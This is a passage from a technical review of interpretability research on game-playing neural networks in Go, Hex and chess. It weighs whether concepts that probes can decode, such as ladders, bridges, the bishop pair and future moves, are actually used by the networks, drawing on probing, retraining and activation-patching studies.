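Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from comments on the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service where stronger players reviewed other people's games. They collected about 10,000 of these games and used the 9,524 played on full-size boards, which had 458,182 comments. For each position, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment. They also wrote rules to detect patterns such as walls, eyes and ladders directly on the board.

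The study probed two networks, one trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games and one, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning much as AlphaGo Zero was. It measured how likely a probe was to score a random position with the concept above a random position without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The board patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, and probes detected them best in early layers. The terms from the comments averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, and probes detected them best in later layers. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks, while "force" scored 0.58.

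The difference between layers is consistent with early layers representing arrangements of stones and later layers representing something closer to a player's judgement. The scores for terms are lower partly because the labels are noisy, since reviewers mention things that are not on the board and omit obvious features. The Go terms were still more predictable than 60 control words, and more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

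A high score can mean little. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "ko" (a repeating capture), "atari" (a threat to capture) or "eye" in the same networks. Presumably reviewers tend to write "opponents" about certain positions, and the probe detects some feature of those positions. The probe for "ko" may work in the same indirect way. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that the networks use any of these concepts to choose moves.

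Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, intervened on Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero. The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 × 19 grid of activations, the same size as the board. The study concerned ladders, in which the attacker threatens capture with every move and the defender keeps extending, so that the stones form a staircase across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the stones. If one of the defender's stones already stands in the ladder's path, this "ladder breaker" lets the group escape, so the attacker should not start the ladder.

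Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether they had a breaker. Without one, Leela Zero's policy head gave the ladder move a typical probability of 39.7%, and with one it gave 3.4%. Du then patched activations from the boards with a breaker into runs on the matching boards without one. The size of the effect is

effect = (log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker))

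where p is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that it reproduced the whole difference between the two boards.

Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall in the ladder move's probability from about 40% to about 6%. The patch changed 1,805 of the more than 460,000 numbers in those layers. The other channels serve as controls, and the largest effect among them was 15.7%, for channel 244. Du did not train a probe, but by the fifth layer channel 118 looked very different on boards with and without a breaker, so the information is plainly readable, and the policy head uses it on these boards.

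"Ladder breaker" may not be the right name for what channel 118 encodes. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones to remove the ladder, the policy output changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. It seems to mark something about the defender's stones that is present with or without a ladder and matters when there is one. Testing whether the network uses such a feature on ordinary positions, where ladders are rare, might therefore show little effect, even if the feature is decisive when there is a ladder. Du's main result also covers only one of the four directions a ladder can run, though two collaborators found similar channels for the other three. The study did not use tree search.

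KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when Du wrote, would have been a poor choice for this experiment. Its input includes hand-written features that mark moves that catch the opponent in a ladder, so a probe could detect ladders even if the network computed nothing about them. Researchers do not appear to have published a causal study of human concepts in KataGo in 2025 or 2026.

The most closely related recent work is on much smaller Go networks and concepts without human names. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, trained agents on a 7 × 7 board, sorted each agent's activations into 64 clusters, and then trained a new policy whose only input was the number of the current cluster. This design guarantees that the policy uses the clusters. Assigning a different cluster to a position changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials.

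Pravetz's second test gave a very different impression of the same clusters. It replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a given cluster came up. This cut the win rate against a standard program from 100% to 51.8% for one cluster, but by less than 5 percentage points for 60 of the 64. Most clusters look almost unused by that measure, though much of this is because they are rare. Those 60 together account for only about 41% of positions. The win rate is also a crude measure, because in one of Pravetz's comparisons a policy that gave the same output for every position won 97.2% of its games. A researcher who measured use by the win rate would count many more unused concepts than one who measured it by the next move.

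### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing a piece on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a draw is impossible. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play to find out whether an AlphaZero-style agent uses what it encodes. The agent had an eight-layer network with 512 activations per layer and used 64 nodes of tree search. Playing first on a 9 × 9 board, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at that size.

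The researchers chose nine concepts that human players learn as patterns of cells:

| Group | Concepts | What the pattern means |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | The player's pieces can connect whatever the opponent does |
| Edge | Edge template | A piece can reach the side of the board whatever the opponent does |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | A run of forced moves along an edge fails (bottleneck) or succeeds (escape) for the attacker |
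| Negative | Dead cell, captured cell | Filling the cell is pointless |

The simplest concept is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour are separated by two empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player already, because that player can answer any intrusion with a move that makes the intruding piece useless. Lovering and colleagues call dead and captured cells negative concepts because they are places where a player should not move.

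#### Probes and shuffled boards

For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 to train the probe and 500 to test it. They placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. Boards without the concept had the same number of pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered. The researchers made two versions of each concept. In the short-term version, the pattern was already connected to the player's sides of the board, so using it was enough to win. In the long-term version, the pattern was isolated from those sides.

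The control resembles the one Hewitt and Liang devised for words, but it scrambles the input instead of the labels. The researchers shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way and trained new probes to predict the original labels. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. The control makes no difference on the raw board, because a linear probe works equally well whatever order the cells come in. A gap in probe accuracy between real and shuffled boards at later layers therefore reflects how the network processes real Hex positions. The gap may exaggerate what the network has learned about a particular pattern, since shuffled boards are unlike anything in its training data.

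Most concepts were much easier to decode from real boards than from shuffled ones, with long-term versions slightly behind short-term ones. The gap was smaller for the negative concepts. It was also small for the ladder concepts, but that seems to be because ladders run along the edges and have few possible arrangements, so even a probe on shuffled boards does well.

Probes decode long-term concepts best from the middle layers and short-term concepts best from the last ones. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts need information from the whole board, or that they feed directly into the choice of move. But a player whose pattern is connected to both of their sides of the board has a won position, so a probe in the last layers could also score well by detecting who is winning, which the network has to compute anyway. The shuffled control would not catch this, because scattering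 the pattern's pieces usually undoes the win too.

#### Tests of play

Lovering and colleagues then built 100 boards for each concept to test the agent's behavior. For the seven positive concepts, they connected the pattern to the agent's sides and gave the opponent a chain that needed only the cells inside the pattern to win. The opponent then moved into the pattern. In a bridge, for example, the opponent took one of the two empty cells and the agent had to take the other. Only the correct reply won, so the agent passed if it won the game. For the two negative concepts, the agent played the rest of the game against itself and passed if it never filled the useless cell.

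By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win. Most of the improvement came about halfway through training. The full agent, with tree search, began to pass the tests for these concepts before the policy head did on its own.

The fully trained agent did worse on the negative concepts, still filling useless cells in 25% of tests. This looks like a concept that is decodable but unused, and Lovering and colleagues suggest that some concepts people find useful may matter little to AlphaZero. Another possible explanation is that training rewarded the agent only for winning, not for winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won position doesn't reduce its reward. When the researchers continued one endgame 100 times, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49. The losing side also has no reason to avoid useless cells, because all its moves lose.

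The 75% of tests that the agent passed are just as hard to interpret. Hex games end before the board is full, so an agent that had no concept of dead cells would still leave many of them empty by chance. But the pass rate rose during training, which suggests that the agent learned something relevant.

#### Why passing a test does not show use

For most of the concepts, the agent improved at the tests before the probes improved at reading the concept. Lovering and colleagues measured this by finding, for each concept, the first checkpoints at which the pass rate and the probe accuracy rose 5% above their starting levels. The ladder concepts were an exception because probes could read them easily from early on. The researchers think that tree search found the right replies first and that the network learned them later, as training pushed its policy head to match the results of the search.

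If so, the probed encoding cannot explain the first improvements in play, because it had not yet improved. Search alone can pass these tests by trying a wrong reply, finding that the opponent completes a chain on the next move, and rejecting it. By the end of training both the skill and the encoding were present. The encoding may by then have been producing the skill, or it may be a by-product of learning to predict which move search would choose.

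Turning off the search would not resolve this because, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could pass every positive test just by blocking a chain that the opponent is about to complete. Suppose the policy head gives a high score to any cell that would finish the opponent's chain and ignores everything else, while a middle layer contains a number that is 1 when there is a bridge and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. A probe could then detect bridges perfectly and the agent would pass all 100 bridge tests, but erasing the number would not change any move.

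The researchers reply that pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, and that an agent would still need the concept as part of blocking the chain. I do not find this convincing. The larger patterns have more empty cells and more possible intrusions, so they could be harder for an agent that only blocks. Boards where the opponent is not about to win would separate the two explanations, but when Lovering and colleagues tried them, the pass rate fell because the agent often chose a slower route to victory. A failure on such a board therefore does not show that the agent has missed the concept.

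Other researchers have made stronger claims about the Hex work than Lovering and colleagues do. McGrath and colleagues describe it as a study of how concepts are both represented and used, and Tomlin and colleagues attribute causal claims to an earlier workshop version. In the 2022 paper, Lovering and colleagues say they ran no counterfactual study and did not show that mistakes in recognising a concept lead to mistakes in using it. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), researchers who call an interpretability method causal usually mean that it uses counterfactual interventions on the network. Such an intervention for the bridge would involve turning search off, erasing the bridge's direction at the layer where the probe detects it best, and checking whether this lowers the probability of the connecting move more than a random deletion of the same size does.

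### What the three games add to a count

The chess, Go and Hex catalogues add many concepts to the list of those known to be decodable, but they do not confirm that any of these concepts is unused. They also do not confirm that any is used, at least not by an experiment on the encoding itself. Any estimate of the unused share therefore depends heavily on how these untested concepts are treated.

Du's ladder channel is a confirmed case of a network using a decodable concept, but it is a poor guide to how often networks do so. Du chose ladders because Leela Zero was already known to play differently when there was a ladder breaker, so some part of the network had to be responsible, and the experiment was a search for that part. A fair estimate would need concepts chosen before anyone knew whether they affected the network's play.

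Concept labels are a further difficulty, especially in Go, because they may not match what the network tracks. Players count a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, to judge how close it is to capture. An expert player who commented on Du's article expects networks to track something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. If so, literal liberties would be decodable because the two counts usually agree, but a careful intervention on the literal count might have no effect. A researcher would then record the concept as unused even though the network uses a better version of it.

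Tests of play like those in Hex can still help find unused concepts, because failing them is more informative than passing. An agent can pass without using the encoding, but if it keeps failing when failure loses the game, its play probably does not depend on the concept the way a human player's would. The dead-cell tests came closest to showing this in Hex, but the failures often made no difference to the result. A better test would use undecided positions, where a wasted move could lose the game, and would also erase the concept's encoding from the network. This need not take much computing. The whole Hex study took about 24 hours on a consumer graphics card, and its agents and code are public.

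## Withholding concepts from Stockfish's training

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how important six chess concepts were to the chess engine Stockfish. The chess, Go and Hex catalogues did not measure the importance of decodable concepts. Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's evaluation network from scratch once for each concept, leaving out every position that showed it. They then matched each resulting engine against one trained on all the positions. They took the loss of strength as the concept's importance and compared it with how accurately probes could read the concept.

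### Stockfish's evaluation network

Stockfish picks its moves with a conventional tree search, and since version 12 in 2020 it has used a small neural network to score the positions it searches. The network has to be fast because Stockfish evaluates about 20 million positions per move, compared with about 20,000 for AlphaZero. The network outputs only a value, not move probabilities, and it learns from a fixed set of positions instead of from self-play. Retraining takes about 12 hours on one consumer graphics card. Pálsson and Björnsson used Stockfish 15.1, the latest version when they began. *PAWN* (2026), a study of piece values, lists Stockfish 18 as the newest.

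The input is a list of zeros and ones for each player. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes a version with 41,024 entries per list. Apart from a few unused ones, each entry stands for one combination of the king's square with another piece's type, colour and square. The first layer turns each list into 256 numbers. Later versions changed the format and sizes but kept the same basic design. The first layer is followed by eight small sub-networks, one for each range of piece counts, and only one runs for any given position. A shortcut also carries a score for each piece on its square directly from the first layer to the output.

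Pálsson and Björnsson probed after the second layer as a compromise. The first layer is linear, so a linear probe on its output still computes only a weighted sum of the input, and a good score there would show little about what the network had computed. Probing deeper layers would have meant dealing with the separate pathways.

They had already probed Stockfish's network in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). The engine still contained its old hand-written scoring function, so they could compare the two. Stockfish's developers removed that function in 2023, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), summarises the results. Linear probes read the old function's material term best and its threats and king-safety terms worst. A weighted sum of the old terms accounted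 for about half of the variation in the network's output. The researchers divided the credit among the terms using Shapley values, which average how much each term adds to the prediction over every order in which the terms can be added. King safety's Shapley value was 0.019 for the network and 0.086 for the hand-written function.

King safety was therefore both hard to decode and weakly related to the output, but this finding covers only Stockfish's own formula for it. In two positions that Pálsson shows, the hand-written function rated the attacker's side as better because of king safety, while the network correctly rated the defender's side as better. The network may assess king safety well in some other way, much as a Go network may track a better version of liberties.

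### Three probes and an autoencoder

The 2023 study relied on linear probes, as most work on games had, and the 2024 study tested whether that was wise. It compared three kinds:

- a linear probe with a ridge penalty on large weights;
- a small neural network with two hidden layers, of 100 and 10 units;
- LightGBM, which adds up the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits on the activations.

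The probing data were a million positions from rated games on the website Lichess. A probe with 50% accuracy did no better than chance.

To check the probes, Pálsson and Björnsson needed a network whose contents they knew. They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reproduce it. The input was a chess position written as 768 zeros and ones, and the narrowest layer had 32 activations. Anything present in the reconstruction must have passed through those 32 activations, so a probe on the reconstruction sets a minimum for what the narrow layer contains. The trained autoencoder reproduced its input with 99.7% accuracy. (An output of all zeros would already score about 96%, since a board holds at most 32 pieces, but 99.7% still means only about two errors per board.)

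The researchers probed both layers throughout training for two simple concepts, whether White has a queen and whether that queen is on its starting square. In the narrow layer, the linear probe's accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. In the reconstruction, accuracy was still rising or had reached 100%, so the narrow layer still held the information, but in a form that a linear probe could not read. The neural-network probe followed the true trend more closely.

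This could explain why linear probes for threats and material imbalance did worse in AlphaZero's later layers. But a chess network, unlike an autoencoder, doesn't have to keep all the information in its input, so the experiment shows only that this explanation is possible.

### Six concepts withheld

For the main experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson chose concepts that come and go during a game and are not too common. Each appeared in less than 14% of the training positions, which came from Leela Chess Zero, another chess engine. The training program skipped the positions containing a given concept and filled each batch with others, so every network trained on the same number of positions, but the networks denied a concept saw less variety.

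Five of the concepts are familiar to chess players. The sixth, exactly five pawns on dark squares, was one the researchers invented because they expected it to be irrelevant. Each handicapped engine played 9,000 games against the full one, 3,000 at each of three search depths (14, 15 and 16). They converted the results into Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. An engine that scores a share s of the available points is weaker by

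Elo loss = 400 × log₁₀((1 − s) / s)

so a score of 46.9% means a loss of about 22 points. Pálsson and Björnsson plotted the probe accuracies without printing the figures, so the table describes them in words.

| Positions withheld | Score against the full engine | Elo loss | Probe accuracy, full network | Probe accuracy after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 | Highest | Clearly lower |
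| Only one player has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 | Almost the same as for knights | Clearly lower |
| Only one player has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 | In between | Similar |
| Only one player has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 | Almost the same as for bishops | Similar |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 | In between | Similar |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 | Lowest | Similar |

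The queen advantage was the easiest concept to decode, and withholding it caused the largest loss of strength. The pawn concept ranked last on both measures, with no significant loss. Probes decoded the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, but withholding the bishop pair caused twice the loss of strength. Chess players would agree that the bishop pair matters more.

The last column shows that, for four of the six concepts, probes did about as well on a network trained without any examples of the concept as on one trained with them. If a network trained without examples of the knight-pair advantage still encodes it, the reason can't be that the advantage was useful in training. The network has to keep track of the pieces anyway, and a probe can work out the advantage from that information. Belinkov's survey describes the same result in language models.

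### Accuracy and importance across the six

Pálsson and Björnsson correlated each concept's Elo loss with probe accuracy on the full network, the fall in accuracy when they withheld the concept, and the margin over an untrained network.

| Probe | Accuracy | Fall after withholding | Margin over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
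| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The researchers conclude that a probe's accuracy in decoding a concept is only a moderate guide to the concept's importance to the network. They recommend using neural-network probes and, where retraining is possible, comparing probe accuracy on networks trained with and without the concept. Using an untrained network as a baseline did not help.

Six concepts are too few to support firm conclusions. A correlation of 0.73 from six points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.97, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.73 is far too small to show that one probe is better. Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss from a line fitted to the other five. Predictions based on plain accuracy missed by an average of 9.6 points with the linear probe and 8.8 with the neural-network probe. Guessing the average loss of the other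 five would have missed by 10.2, so plain accuracy was almost no help in predicting the loss.

The fall in accuracy was a much better predictor, with an average error of 3.7 points for the neural-network probe. But calculating it requires retraining the network, and anyone who has done that could play the games instead.

The way the labels are defined also makes the accuracies hard to compare. Four of the concepts are true when only one player has something, which a linear probe can't compute from the pieces alone. Let (q, r) record whether White and Black have a queen, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For any linear score, the two unequal cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same total as the two equal cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the probe can't put both unequal cases above a threshold and both equal ones below it. It can succeed only if the network has already combined the pieces in a non-linear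 way, or if something else on the board indicates the answer.

The pawn concept has a similar problem. Even if the network stored the exact number of pawns on dark squares, a linear probe on that number could separate high counts from low ones, but not five from both four and six. The poor score for this concept may be due more to its requirement of an exact count than to what the network encodes.

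### What the loss of strength measures

Pálsson and Björnsson call their method "amnesic-like", after the amnesic probing of BERT, but they trained new networks instead of editing a finished one. A new network can compensate for the withheld concept, and how it does so affects the result.

A network trained without positions where only one player has the bishop pair still trains on one bishop against none, so it can learn what a first bishop is worth. But it has no examples of two bishops against one. If it values the second bishop like the first, it will miss the bonus for having both. Valuing a second knight like the first would overvalue it, if a second knight is worth slightly less.

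Pálsson and Björnsson fitted each network's output with a weighted sum of the differences in piece counts, then divided each weight by that of a pawn. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight. These specific errors are good evidence that withholding a concept changed more than the network's general quality.

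They also suggest that the Elo loss measures how wrong a network goes when it has to guess a concept's value from related positions. A finished network could depend heavily on a concept that would cost very little to withhold, because the guess would be nearly right. The queen shows how good the guesses can be. After training without any position in which only one player had a queen, the network valued a queen only about half a pawn too low. (Positions with two queens against one were still in the data.)

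Some of the loss may be unrelated to the named concept. Positions where only one player has two rooks include many in which someone has given up a rook for a bishop or a knight, a common trade that is hard to judge. The network trained without these positions lost 11.7 points even though the value it gave a second rook hardly changed, so it may have become worse at evaluating those trades. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that withholding a concept could also remove valuable correlated ones, and they call for closer study.

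The pawn concept is only a partial control. It shows that withholding positions does not always do harm, but a network that trains on positions with four and six dark-square pawns can interpolate to five, whereas a network with no examples of a lone queen has to extrapolate. A stricter control would withhold an equally large and distinctive group of positions that has no bearing on who is winning. Training the full network several times would also help, because the margins in the table reflect chance in the games but not variation between training runs.

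Playing strength is also a broad measure. Withholding a rare concept can lower Elo only slightly even if the concept decides the games in which it occurs, and a search 14 to 16 moves deep (counting each player's moves separately) will correct some of the network's mistakes before Stockfish chooses a move.

The most serious mismatch is between the labels the probes predicted and the information an evaluation needs. The probe's label for the bishop pair is the same whichever player has it, but a useful evaluation must favour the player who does. Suppose the network uses a number that is positive when White has the bishop pair and negative when Black has it, and also contains that number's absolute value but doesn't use it. The probe would read the absolute value. Erasing that would change nothing, yet withholding the positions from training would still make the network about 22 points worse.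 The bishop pair would therefore count as important by Pálsson and Björnsson's measure, even though the encoding the probe found was unused.

An erasure experiment on the finished network would distinguish these cases, but the 2024 study did not include one. For the queen and the other pieces, the experiment would have to account for the shortcut from the first layer, which could carry their value to the output even if the second layer held no information about them.

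### Later advice on reading probes

In the thesis, Pálsson puts more weight on how accuracy changes between experiments than on any single accuracy score. Even a change can mislead if the probe is linear, as the autoencoder showed. Pálsson also points to the two Go networks that Tomlin and colleagues probed. One played at roughly 1,900 Elo and the other reportedly at over 5,000, yet probes found much the same concepts in both, so the probe scores barely reflect the difference in strength.

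Pálsson also warns that the other common method, fitting a network's output with a weighted sum of concepts, detects only concepts that favour one player. Opposite-coloured bishops, for example, tend to make an endgame harder to win for whoever is ahead. A network could use them to move its evaluation towards a draw, and the weighted sum would not detect this.

The thesis suggests that future work interpret the results of linear and non-linear probes together. That seems better than the 2024 recommendation to prefer neural-network probes, at least for counting unused concepts. A neural-network probe can combine piece counts into "only one player has two knights" by itself, even if the network it examines never does. Treating every such concept as decodable would add many unused concepts to the count only because the probe computed them.

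## Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

A chess player who gives up a knight usually has the follow-up in mind, such as a pawn taking the knight and the rook then giving checkmate. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether a chess network encodes such follow-ups and uses them to choose its first move. Unlike the work on AlphaZero and Stockfish, their study both probed a finished network and edited its activations.

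The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues left out the tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network. Even without search, a similar Leela network is rated above 2600 on Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

This version of Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Information moves between squares through attention heads, 24 in each layer. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much one square receives from the other, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. The policy head then scores a move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved, so they looked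 for them in those squares' activations.

### Puzzles that need look-ahead

The study started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. Here, a move means one player's turn, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up.

Many puzzles are easy to solve from surface features, so the researchers used a much smaller Leela network as a filter. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and the large network gave each at least 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was nearly forced. Two later papers that reuse this filter put the small network's thresholds at 5% and 70%. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, the first two moves land on the same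 square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

Activation patching also needs a second board for each puzzle. The researchers made hundreds of small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and looked for one that made the winning move fail for a subtle reason. The change had to lower the large network's probability for that move below 10% while hardly affecting the small network. From the changes that passed, they chose the one that altered the small network's move probabilities least. The difference between the two boards should then mainly affect what the large network can do and the small one cannot.

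### Three lines of evidence

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Unsurprisingly, the square where the boards differ matters most in early layers, and the first move's destination matters most in late layers. But in the middle layers, the third move's destination becomes important. Patching it at layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among all the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

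The second line of evidence concerns how the information travels between squares. Patching L12H12, a head in layer 12, had a larger average effect than patching any other head. Its largest weight is often the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network probably has other routes for this information.

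Other heads have weights that follow the movement of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's destination square, except back to its starting square. This should hide the consequences of the move without hiding the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Blocking heads for the wrong pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

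The third line of evidence is a probe for the third move's destination. It gives each square y a score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_f)

where h_y holds the activations of square y, h_f holds those of the first move's destination, and U and V are matrices that training adjusts. The square with the highest score is the prediction. This is a bilinear probe, since it multiplies two sets of activations, and is therefore more flexible than the linear probes used on AlphaZero. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

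None of these results alone would be enough to show look-ahead. The probe could be computing the follow-up from ordinary information about attacks and pins. The patched square could matter for reasons unrelated to the third move, since patching replaces everything stored there. But the same square is important in the middle layers, sends information to the square where the network scores the first move, and loses much of its influence when the attention heads for the relevant piece are blocked from using it. An explanation without look-ahead would have to account for all of this. The value head gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on the choice of output.

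Jenner and colleagues did not run the most direct test of use, which would be to change the identity of the third move while leaving the rest of the square's activations alone. They also selected positions where look-ahead was likely, and say that the network may not use it everywhere. The effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 did more damage than zeroing the one from the third move's square.

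### Longer lines and the opponent's replies

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to lines of five and seven moves and sorted puzzles by which moves share a destination square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, while in a 123 puzzle all three squares differ. This sorting matters because the opponent's reply can only have a separate effect if it lands on a different square from the other moves.

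| Move | What probes find | Effect of patching its destination |
|---|---|---|
| Second (opponent) | High accuracy, but a random network also scores fairly well | No significant direct effect |
| Third (player) | High accuracy | Large in 112 puzzles, smaller in others |
| Fourth (opponent) | Readable, but less accurately than the fifth | No significant direct effect |
| Fifth (player) | Readable, less accurately than the third | Strong in 11223 puzzles, barely visible in 11233 |
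| Seventh (player) | Only slightly better than on a random network | Small |

One of Cruz's experiments also comes close to the missing test of the third move's identity. It used 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each first move had its own follow-up. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. That increase would be less likely if the square merely held something the network needs to play well. The samples are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each plotted group, and the effects varied between groups.

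The opponent's replies are harder to interpret. Probes can find them, but patching their squares does not noticeably lower the odds of the right first move. The simplest explanation is that the network encodes the reply but doesn't use it. Because its training covers positions with either side to move, it might compute likely moves for both sides and then choose its own without using the opponent's. Cruz leans towards the other explanation, that the replies affect the choice indirectly, in a way that patching misses.

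One reason to take the indirect reading seriously, as Jenner and colleagues point out, is that suppressing the opponent's best reply need not make the first move look worse. Suppose a sacrifice allows two replies, one that leaves the player with a 70% chance of winning and one that lets the player checkmate at once. The opponent will choose the first, so the sacrifice is worth 70%. If an experimenter removes that reply from the calculation, the value rises to 100%, and the sacrifice is still the best move. The patching experiment looks for a fall in the odds of the sacrifice, but a network that used replies exactly as a careful player does would not show one.

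The choice of puzzles adds to the problem. Patching can only reveal information that differs between the two boards. Because the filter keeps puzzles with an obvious reply, and the alterations are small, the same reply will often be best on both boards. Patching its square would then replace one encoding of the reply with a nearly identical one. Also, if the probe has the same form as the original one, it compares each square with the first move's destination, so some of the information it reads may be stored at that destination rather than at the patched square.

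Some evidence suggests that information about the opponent's options influences the move choice in another form. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a newer Leela network into separate features and steered them one at a time. In one position, they traced how the squares defended by an enemy rook affect the probability of a queen move. A network could account for replies through the squares the opponent's pieces can reach, without using an explicit prediction of the next move. But this is a single case study, and it does not show that the encoding Cruz's probe found has any effect.

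The replies should therefore be counted as undetermined. A better test would use positions where exactly one reply refutes a tempting first move. If the network uses its encoding of that reply, erasing the encoding should make the tempting move more probable. The published tests were not designed to detect such an increase.

### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, examines puzzles that the network gets wrong. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to read off the network's move probabilities at every layer, switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the policy head. They use the term "forgotten puzzles" for the many cases in which the right move ranked first at some middle layer and then dropped from first place.

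In one example, the winning move is a rook sacrifice. Its probability is 88% after layer 10 and 61% at the second-to-last layer, but only 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move has 40%. The researchers found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using similar filters for both. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked.

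A correct move could top the list at a middle layer by luck. Most of the solutions are checks or captures, and the middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves, so this preference alone might sometimes put the right move first. To rule this out as a general explanation, the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Probes found the third move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles. Part of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones. In 86% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than almost any patch of a random square.

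The L12H12 experiment gave the clearest result. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the final output assigned the winning move a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the weight that carries information from the third move's square reduced this to 1.0%. The same cut lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of all forgotten puzzles.

The researchers also looked at 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the one weight removed the right move from first place at that layer in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. Also cutting the matching weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. The second head partly makes up for the loss of the first, so cutting only one understates how much the network uses the information.

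The network thus encodes the follow-up, which raises the odds of the right move, but something else lowers them more. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step and loses that rank in the final processing step before the output heads. The researchers attribute the reversal to a learned preference for safe play, and steering against that preference recovers the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

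Leela's policy head is trained to match a tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so the reversal goes against the training target. A preference for safety presumably works well in the ordinary positions that make up most of training and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

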